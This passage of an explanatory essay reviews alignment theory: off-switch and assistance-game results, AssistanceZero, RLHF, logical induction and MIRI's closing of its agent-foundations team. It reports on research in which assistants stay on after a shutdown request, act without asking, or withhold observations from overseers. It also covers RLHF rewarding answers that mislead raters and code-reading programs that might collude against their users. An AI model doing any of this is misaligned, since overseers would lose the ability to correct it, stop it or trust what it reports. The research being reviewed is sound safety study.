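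The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's model is right, so Carey's example doesn't refute it. The example does show that the theorem gives the least protection when the designers have made a mistake, and the possibility of such a mistake is the usual reason to have an off switch. Russell's reply depends on designers being able to choose a prior broad enough to include the truth, and even a broad prior can fail if there is an error in the code that interprets the evidence.

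In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave relaxed other assumptions of the theorem. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to a bad proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot does better to stay on and propose something else. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. If answering each question takes the human some effort, the robot will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave found that the robots in their examples usually failed mildly, by pausing or gathering information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. Gleave added that he would rather have an assistant that asks when it is unsure than one that asks before every small action, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. He acknowledged that Carey's objection applies to that condition.

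### Assistants that know things their users don't

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

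| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The best possible assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though the two have exactly the same goals.

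Giving the human enough information can solve this problem. When the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant always defers. But Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or adding a limited communication channel makes the optimal assistant defer less often. Carey and Everitt had anticipated part of the problem in *Human Control* (2023), which analyses shutdown with the causal diagrams of the first programme. One of their four conditions for an assistance-game agent to shut down appropriately is that it knows what the human has observed.

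*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goals might still reduce what the human can see. The assistant may have private information that it can convey only by choosing what to let the human see. It may want to learn the human's preferences by watching how they choose without some piece of information. Or the human may make more mistakes when they have all the facts, so the assistant simplifies the decision. So an overseer who catches an assistant withholding information can't conclude from this alone that its goals are wrong.

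Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. Few users of a real assistant know its policy in that sense.

The Berkeley group and its collaborators did the work on partial observation, which narrowed the group's own best-known theorem. Carey's objection was also a calculation in a variant of the same model. Researchers could settle these points by proof or arithmetic because they shared a formalism. The argument over fully updated deference has been harder to settle because it depends on what prior someone could actually write down, and the formalism takes the prior as given.

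### AssistanceZero

Assistance games were defined in 2016, but their first large test, a building task in the video game Minecraft, came nine years later. One obstacle was computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues converted an assistance game into a problem for a single decision-maker, in which each move had to specify what the human would do under every possible θ. The number of moves therefore grew exponentially with the number of reward parameters. In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed that exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but published experiments still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

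*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, in which an assistant tries to help a human build a house without seeing the human's plan. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and every incorrect one loses a point. The assistant can make useful guesses because houses have a predictable structure. For example, it can dig out a foundation once it has seen the outline, but it needs much more specific knowledge to add decorations.

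Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it collects. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. Without the plan, it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess at the same time. The reward signal was also very noisy, because even a sensible guess sometimes lost a point and the reward depended partly on what the human did. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

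AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on known rules and a known score, but an assistant knows neither the human's next move nor the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict both. The search then uses those predictions to estimate what would follow from each possible action and choose one. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set.

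| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most helpful adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the advantage came from what the network had learned and not from extra computation during play.

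The other obstacle was simulating the human realistically, because an assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may be useless to real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that maximised the score built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with search. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced the number of actions this simulated human took from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained by imitation reduced it only to 241.

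In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one wrong block, AssistanceZero would often remove others like it.

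These results are good evidence that a large assistance game can be solved, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual way of training assistants. The imitation-trained assistant represented only the first stage of the usual training, and its examples of expert help came from nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the later stage, in which people compare answers, because it is hard to judge a Minecraft move in isolation. The experiments measured helpfulness but not willingness to accept shutdown, which had been the main subject of the theory. AssistanceZero finds the best response to one fixed model of a human, whereas a solution under the 2016 definition is the best pair of policies for the human and the assistant.

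Theorists have since made progress on finding good pairs of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's wishes can change every round. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed learning algorithm.

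*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a robot can solve exactly in a single step. In its example, a person wants one of two block shapes. For shape A, the only efficient next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person is acting efficiently therefore treats a side placement as only twice as likely if the person wants A as if they want B. If it starts out 25% confident in A, a side placement raises its confidence to 40%, and it still builds B. When its initial confidence in A is below a third, a person who wants A can't stop it from building B. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it would infer A from a side placement, because anyone who wanted B would have used the top. The paper still describes assistance games in general as largely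 intractable, a year after AssistanceZero.

### Why RLHF became the standard instead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It became the usual method for AI assistants while researchers were testing assistance games on small grids. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games are better in principle. People sometimes give high ratings to answers that only look good, so RLHF can reward a model for misleading them. It also typically scores one reply at a time, which gives the model little reason to ask a clarifying question that would help later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, so the model gains nothing by fooling the user.

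Part of that advantage comes from the definition. Training requires a way to calculate the reward. In Minecraft, a program can compare the building with the plan, but nobody has such a plan for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Any substitute for the plan may be open to the same kind of manipulation as human ratings.

RLHF was also much easier to use. A developer needs a language model, some prompts and people to compare the answers. An assistance game also requires probabilities over everything a user might want, a way to plan under that uncertainty, and a model of how people respond to the assistant. Astral Codex Ten's essay adds that modern training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and it is not clear where a designer would insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that this was a problem for deep learning, not for AI in general, and pointed to AlphaZero,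 which still relies on old-fashioned search alongside its neural network. AssistanceZero later used the same combination, but the leading chatbots had been developed from language models.

The two approaches are more closely related than this competition suggests. Emmons and colleagues note that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games. On that view, the theory describes the problem and RLHF is a rough solution to it, so RLHF's success doesn't show that the theory was wrong. Still, developers were able to build useful assistants without solving the full game.

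Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to apply assistance games to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden reward parameter. One language model would play the user. Another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so an assistant that merely convinced the simulated user of its success would still score badly. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

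Two papers from 2026 come close to this plan. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained small language models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, in conversations with simulated users. It varied only the simulated user, keeping the judge and scoring rules fixed, then tested the assistants on tasks from real people. Laidlaw and colleagues had faced the same question about realistic partners in their Minecraft work. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the theory influenced practice, because anyone who wants a chatbot to handle long conversations might think of training it with a simulated user.

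*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) compared two sources of reward for such training. Assistants did better, with far less computation, when the reward came from the simulated user rather than an external judge. This complicates the case for the 2025 plan, which used a separate judge so that an assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user.

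## What has logical induction produced?

Logical induction is about what a reasoner should believe while a calculation is unfinished, whereas causal incentive analysis and assistance games are about what a machine is trying to achieve. Work on logical induction has produced a definition of reasonable belief during an unfinished calculation, an algorithm that satisfies the definition, and dozens of theorems about any reasoner that does. The algorithm is far too slow for real problems, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use.

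Logical induction was meant to address a problem that arises in ordinary mathematics. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, mathematicians had reason to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. But probability theory offers no way to calculate how much more confident, because it assumes logical omniscience. If the conjecture is provable, its probability is already 1, and new evidence can't change it. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested applying the rules of probability only once someone has proved the connection between two statements, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

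### What the criterion requires

The definition describes a market that opens every day forever. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly outputs what it has proved. Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The traders are computer programs that read the price history and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

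Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings separately in each possible world. A world labels every statement true or false in a way that fits what the prover has published and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A share bought at price *p* gains 1 − *p* in worlds where the statement is true and loses *p* in worlds where it is false. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds still possible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

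A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail this test, because a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the prover had published the theorem.

Traders can also profit from statements that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, spending $5. At least one of the statements is true in every world still possible, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader can make this profit without working out which statement is true or what either one means.

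The digits of π show how the criterion produces sensible probabilities. Consider claims that particular digits are 7, where the digits are so far out that the prover takes a very long time to reach each one. If the market prices these claims at 5 cents each, a trader can buy one share in each of 1,000 claims for $50. Roughly one digit in ten is a 7, so when the prover settles the claims, about 100 turn out to be true and the trader collects $1 for each, or about $100. It can then spend $50 on the next 1,000 claims, and so on, so its profits grow without end while its possible loss stays limited. If the price were stuck at 12 cents, a trader could instead sell 1,000 shares for $120 and later pay out about $100. The price must approach 10 cents to leave traders nothing to exploit.

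This argument assumes that no fast strategy can pick out a subset of the claims in which 7s are unusually common or rare. It also applies only in the long run. A market could price the first million claims at 5 cents and still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only about $50,000 from them, which is a finite sum.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices at which none of them can make unlimited profits.

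The algorithm first lists all the traders by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit. On day *n* it runs the first *n* traders on the list. A program that exceeds its time limit or doesn't output a valid order makes no trade that day.

The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. It creates one version of the trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and scales down each version's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any world still possible. A version that has lost its whole budget stops trading.

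Next, the algorithm merges all these versions into a single trader by dividing the orders of the *k*th trader with budget *b* by 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> and adding up the results. For example, the third trader with a budget of $2 contributes one thirty-second of its orders. The merged trader can lose at most $2 in total. But if any trader on the list has unlimited profits, any fixed fraction of those profits is unlimited too. The merged trader therefore exploits any market that a single trader on the list exploits, so the algorithm only has to defeat this one trader.

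The remaining step is to set the prices, which is circular because the merged trader's orders depend on them. Suppose one trader thinks a statement is worth 90 cents and buys 0.9 − *p* shares at a price of *p* dollars, while another thinks it is worth 30 cents and buys 0.3 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. The merged trader then buys 1.2 − 2*p* shares, which is zero when the price is 60 cents, because the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3.

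With many statements, the algorithm has to find prices for all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an adjustment that raises each statement's price by the number of shares of that statement the merged trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the merged trader can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make a profit.

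Brouwer's theorem applies only if the orders change gradually as prices change, so Garrabrant and colleagues require this of every trader. The statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" shows why. Suppose traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50. Below 50 cents the statement would be true and everyone would buy, and from 50 cents up it would be false and everyone would sell, so no price would be stable. If traders must switch gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

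The algorithm finds prices by brute force, trying one set of fractions after another until the merged trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n* in any world. These gains total less than $1 however many days pass, so the merged trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of the requirements that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about unproved statements. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two: that a computer can carry it out, and that efficient traders can't exploit it when its probabilities are used as prices for bets. They then proved that versions of ten more follow from the second. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would profit if the prices lacked the property in question.

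| Property | How prices might lack it | The trade that would exploit them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convergence | The price of a statement swings between 40 and 60 cents for ever | Buy at 40, sell at 60, repeat |
| Consistency in the limit | A statement settles at 30 cents and its negation at 50 | Buy both for 80 cents, since one of them must be worth $1 |
| Learning patterns | Provable statements of some easily generated kind keep falling below 90 cents | Buy when they fall, wait for the proof, repeat |
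| Lack of bias | Statements priced at 80 cents turn out true only 60% of the time | Sell them |

Logical induction learns patterns that predict claims before the prover confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The prover can confirm the claim for a particular input only by running the program, which might take a million days. The criterion guarantees that for large enough *n*, the price of the claim about input *n* is already close to $1 on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose conjectures often came without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

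The theorem guarantees unbiased prices only if the proportion of true claims approaches a fixed value, or if results arrive quickly enough for the market to adjust to each one before pricing the next claim. To see why, imagine groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 claims, and so on, each with its own unpredictable digit of π. The claims in a group are all true if its digit is even and all false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for every claim, but after each large group, nearly all the claims so far have had the same outcome, so the prices look badly wrong.

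MIRI was especially interested in what a reasoner should believe about itself, because an advanced AI system might have to predict its own future conclusions. In a logical inductor, today's price for a statement approaches the price that the market expects to set later. If the market expected the price to rise tomorrow, traders would buy the statement today. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign the statement a probability above 95%, is at least 95%. Results from the 1930s rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely only on formal proof.

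Self-trust has to allow for paradoxes. For a statement that is true exactly when its price on a given day is below 80 cents, prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

### What the guarantees leave out

Nearly all these properties hold only in the limit. The theorems do not specify how long that takes, and no program could calculate it in general. Suppose a program could give, for each provable statement, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually be under one of the thresholds after its deadline. But no program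 can decide provability for every statement of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

On any particular day the prices may be nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that does not yet reliably price two statements together at or below the price of each one alone. On day 17 it might price the second statement at 1 cent and the combination of both at 12 cents. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the combined price by the second statement's price, which would make the first statement 1,200% likely given the second. Their definition caps such results at 100%, which simplifies the theorems but does not correct the day-17 prices.

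Logical inductors also never become certain of some general truths. If arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, a logical inductor comes to expect that any given search for a contradiction will fail. But the price of the statement "arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1, because the axioms of arithmetic can't prove it. This limitation comes from a conflict between requirements. One of the 17 is that seeing every example of a general law should lead to certainty about the law, and no computable method can meet this requirement while also being consistent in the limit.

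The algorithm also has no way to spend the available time on the few statements that matter for a decision. It assigns probabilities to whatever statements its traders trade. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Philosophers and game theorists

The conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the main properties and refers readers to the longer paper for the proofs. Philosophers had been working on the problem for decades, and some kept working on it without using the result.

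Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, considers a student who has just learned truth tables and meets a complicated formula that is a logical truth. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it before finishing the table. Standard Dutch book arguments imply otherwise, because they count a set of bets as irrational if it loses in every logically possible world. Following a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, Pettigrew counts the bets as irrational only if they lose in every world the person has not yet ruled out. On this view, learning a logical truth works like learning any other fact, by eliminating worlds. Logical ignorance is irrational when the expected benefit of working out the answer outweighs the effort.

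Pettigrew does not cite logical induction, although the two approaches have much in common. Both replace the logically possible worlds with a larger set that shrinks as reasoning proceeds. However, Pettigrew's condition on beliefs at a single time allows someone to be 99% sure that 1,000 far-off digits of π are all 7, if they have not ruled out a world in which that is true. A logical inductor can't keep making this kind of mistake forever. But Pettigrew's theory applies to a real person on a particular day, and it covers the decision to think further, which logical induction leaves out.

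Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, wrote that philosophers still lacked a satisfying way to avoid logical omniscience within a Bayesian framework, and that some proposals only replace it with another idealisation. The same objection could apply to logical induction, since its guarantees are for a reasoner with unlimited time. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, instead represent one state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for use in a different kind of choice, so that new batches of obvious logical information become available as a person's attention shifts.

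Other researchers have extended the approach toward decision-making. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of bounded inductive rationality, in which an agent faces an endless series of choices, keeps testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, and follows those whose predictions prove accurate.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction as a tool for studying programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Versions with limited computing time either find the proof in time or don't, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the statement "my opponent cooperates" and adjust it as the search for a proof continues. Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed logical induction for this role, as a replacement for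 the all-knowing reasoners in game theory. *Math for AI safety* also warns that programs that understand each other this well might collude against the people they work for.

### Training language models against traders

The idea came closest to a trained AI system in September 2026, when Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, used simulated traders to make language models more consistent. The traders look for sets of bets that guarantee a profit when placed at the probabilities a model gives for related statements. For example, a model might give 80% to a statement and, when asked separately, 50% to its negation. If a share pays $1 when its statement is true, a trader who sells half a share of each receives 65 cents and must pay out 50 cents whichever statement is true, for a certain profit of 15 cents.

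Dragonevskiy credits logical induction as one source of the method but does not run a logical inductor. The method's traders can combine only a limited number of statements in one bet, and they bet on a finite set of statements. Checking full consistency would be intractable in general, so the method only checks small groups of statements at a time.

Before training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were nearly consistent when the question's format stayed the same. Changing the format or negating the statement let traders make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy argues that more data would not fix this. Suppose half the writers in a training set assert a claim and half deny it, and each group has its own style. A perfect imitator of the text might then give the claim a 70% probability when the question is in one style and 30% when it is in the other. A trader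 could buy at 30 cents and sell at 70, and would profit whether or not the claim is true.

Training against the traders cut their profits from negation to about a hundredth of the original level. However, in half of the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers, which are an easy way to be consistent. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing task accuracy.

The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost totally confident on most questions, so some of the apparent improvement was overconfidence. The method also does not stop a model from stating falsehoods, since a consistent set of beliefs can be false. Logical induction has some protection against this because its prover keeps supplying correct answers, but a language model has no such prover for questions about history or medicine.

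### Was this the right problem to solve?

Logical induction holds up well as an answer to the question it was meant to answer. A single requirement yields most of what earlier writers had asked for, and researchers outside MIRI still use the result as a standard treatment of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues called it a partial solution, mainly because of its running time and because it does not cover how to choose what to think about next. Reviews of the paper later helped change a funder's mind about MIRI.

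In its autumn 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI described a "very ambitious" benchmark it had set the year before: a "fully naturalized AIXI", or theory of embedded agents, by 2020. MIRI thought logical induction was a promising step towards this theory, but Demski and Garrabrant still listed the theory as missing in 2019.

The harder problems in aligning trained networks have been how to specify what people want and how to tell whether a model is reporting honestly. A lack of good probabilities for unproved mathematics has not held up that work. Perfectly consistent beliefs would not, for example, make the evaluation simulator from the work on eliciting latent knowledge any more honest. None of the follow-up work described above runs a logical inductor inside a deployed system.

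MIRI could reply that it was never trying to align the networks of the time. In 2016 it told donors that it was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques", which it hoped to inspire. This was a bet on what kind of AI developers would build, and so far they have built larger trained networks. The theoretical need for an account of logical uncertainty is more lasting. Standard assistance games, for example, assume that players know all the logical consequences of their information, and a theorist who wanted to drop that assumption would need such an account.

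Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for another kind of practical benefit. They pointed to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Its basic recipe, now common in machine learning, is to consult many expert algorithms, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. Garrabrant's group expected logical induction to supply a similar recipe in which the experts look for inconsistencies in a shared set of beliefs. The comparison shows that an impractical algorithm can resemble useful ones, but not that engineers needed Solomonoff's theory to find the useful ones. Dragonevskiy's traders fit the new recipe fairly well, though they also draw directly on the older Dutch book arguments.

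## Why did MIRI close its agent-foundations team, and what does that show?

MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team, which included the first author of *Logical Induction*, less than eight years after publishing that paper. Its leaders said that time was too short, but they did not say that the theory was mistaken. The decision was one of several changes of direction, and people who cite it often treat two of them as one.

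### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and the institute turned to alignment. For years it put much of its effort into public outreach, including an annual conference. In 2013, under its new name, it cut back on outreach and made mathematical research its priority.

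MIRI (2013) gave two main reasons for moving from outreach to mathematical research. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge were starting to do outreach with more prestige than MIRI had. It was also easier to interest academics in mathematics, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting. The hope of outside scrutiny helped persuade MIRI to start developing its own formalisms, though it is usually an argument for borrowing existing ones.

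The agent-foundations agenda followed in 2014. MIRI (2016) planned to divide its time between that agenda and a new one on machine learning, led by Jessica Taylor. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) included executive director Nate Soares's scores for MIRI's progress on each topic, where 1 means limited progress and 5 means sizable progress.

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
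| Logical uncertainty, and learning by an agent that is part of its world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating designers' errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Soares's forecasts for 2017 were low partly because MIRI intended to spend fewer hours on this research. The earlier scores show good progress on how a machine should reason, but very little on how to tell it what people want or how to keep it safe when people specify that incorrectly. For the last of these, error tolerance, Soares had predicted a 3 in both 2015 and 2016 and recorded a 1 both times.

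### The programme that failed in 2020

In 2017 MIRI began research that aimed to replace the basis of modern machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score, and the result is very hard to interpret. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for other methods of optimisation that would apply just as broadly but be transparent from the start. Researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI also thought this work would be easier to scale up, because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

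Soares gave several reasons for keeping most of the results private. Insights about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI, and researchers who worried about this had been holding back ideas. He expected MIRI to lose collaborators, feedback and donations because of the secrecy, but he thought the research would still go faster. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon.

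His "largely failed" verdict two years later was about this programme, not agent foundations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) ties the disappointment to the research described in 2018. When a forum reader took the announcement to mean MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a staff member replied that MIRI was scaling back only the newer directions.

In the same announcement, MIRI praised two new theories. Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames derives the boundary between an agent and its environment instead of assuming it. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner considers.

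The 2020 failure is still relevant to the choice between adapting and inventing. MIRI thought the existing foundations were unfit and tried to build new ones, which is a very ambitious form of inventing. It also spent heavily, going from a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, the year of *Logical Induction*, to spending of $7.7 million in 2020, when the newer programme was its largest focus. But MIRI published almost none of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea was bad or MIRI carried it out badly, and Soares was unsure too. The failure probably counts against inventing, but it is hard to say how much.

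### From research to policy

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported research on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. Its strategy changed in 2023 because new language models, including GPT-4, were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, and because politicians and the public took warnings about human extinction more seriously than its leaders had expected. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also said that neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much progress on alignment relative to what was needed.

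MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still described the institute as supporting various programmes of technical research. Two months later, MIRI announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute, but they had become pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior managers considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's charitable status, but decided to part ways.

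At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to hold $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, so it did not need to close the team to stay solvent. It wanted to hire for its new communications and policy teams, so the decision was about how to spend its money.

### Wrong, irrelevant or too late?

One could take the closure as evidence that the team's results were wrong, that they were irrelevant to alignment, or that too little time was left for the research to become useful.

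Nothing in MIRI's statements suggests that the results were wrong. When MIRI announced the departure, it called some of the team's work "stellar" and mentioned no errors in it.

It is harder to rule out irrelevance as a reason for the closure. The lack of practical applications can't have surprised MIRI in 2024, because Soares had written six years earlier that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction and were not meant to. But MIRI's leaders also seem to have doubted that agent foundations would get far enough, and not only because of limited time.

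In an online discussion of the June announcement, one reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause in AI development would drop the kind of research a pause is meant to allow. A MIRI staff member, who personally thought it was good that the research existed, replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". This suggests that the leaders had objections besides a shortage of time, since a long enough pause would have solved that problem.

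Soares and Yudkowsky instead wanted researchers to use a pause to find ways to make humans smarter, for example by copying minds onto computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. They thought people should not attempt to align such powerful systems at their current level of ability. The reader who asked about the pause had anticipated this kind of answer, and pointed out that smarter successors would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that MIRI was the best place for the work. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. That reader now thought the researchers would be better off in an institution of their own than in one that had lost hope in their work.

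MIRI's statements support the third explanation, lack of time, most directly. By 2017, MIRI's staff had raised their estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2035. In 2020 Soares gave up on the newer programme partly because he thought it was moving too slowly for the time available. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

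Judging whether research will arrive too late requires estimating both how long it will take and how much time is left. Suppose a programme needs another 15 years. Someone who expects AGI in 25 years could reasonably fund it. If that person then revises the estimate to nine years, they would expect the programme to finish too late, although nothing about the research has changed. MIRI did not estimate how long agent foundations would take when it explained the closure, so an outsider can't tell how much of its pessimism came from slow research and how much from fast progress in AI.

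A shorter deadline is also a problem for researchers who adapt existing mathematics, because theorems about causal diagrams or assistance games would have to become useful within the same nine years. MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that their disappointment with their own work had not made them any less pessimistic about the alternatives. Their decision to close the team is therefore weak evidence for adapting existing mathematics over inventing new mathematics. It is better evidence about the prospects of agent foundations, since Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well and had backed it for years.

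### Disagreement inside MIRI

When MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024, one staff member added a dissenting note. The staff member accepted a short-term push on policy but argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They also wanted the research to change, with more experimental work and more research that could support regulation, such as safety standards. They thought experience from agent foundations could help supply the theory behind such standards.

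A MIRI employee defended the team much more warmly during MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025. Asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and which had failed, the employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. But the employee also called a later research push the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee was therefore partly judging whether each project had been worth trying, which makes "slam dunk" weaker evidence of what agent foundations achieved than it sounds.

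### What the researchers did next

Abram Demski, a member of the team and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, was still looking for funding a little over a month after the team left. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024) that much of his research time that year had gone to the discussions that led to the closure and to searching for grants and jobs. He set up a page where people could pay for his work directly.

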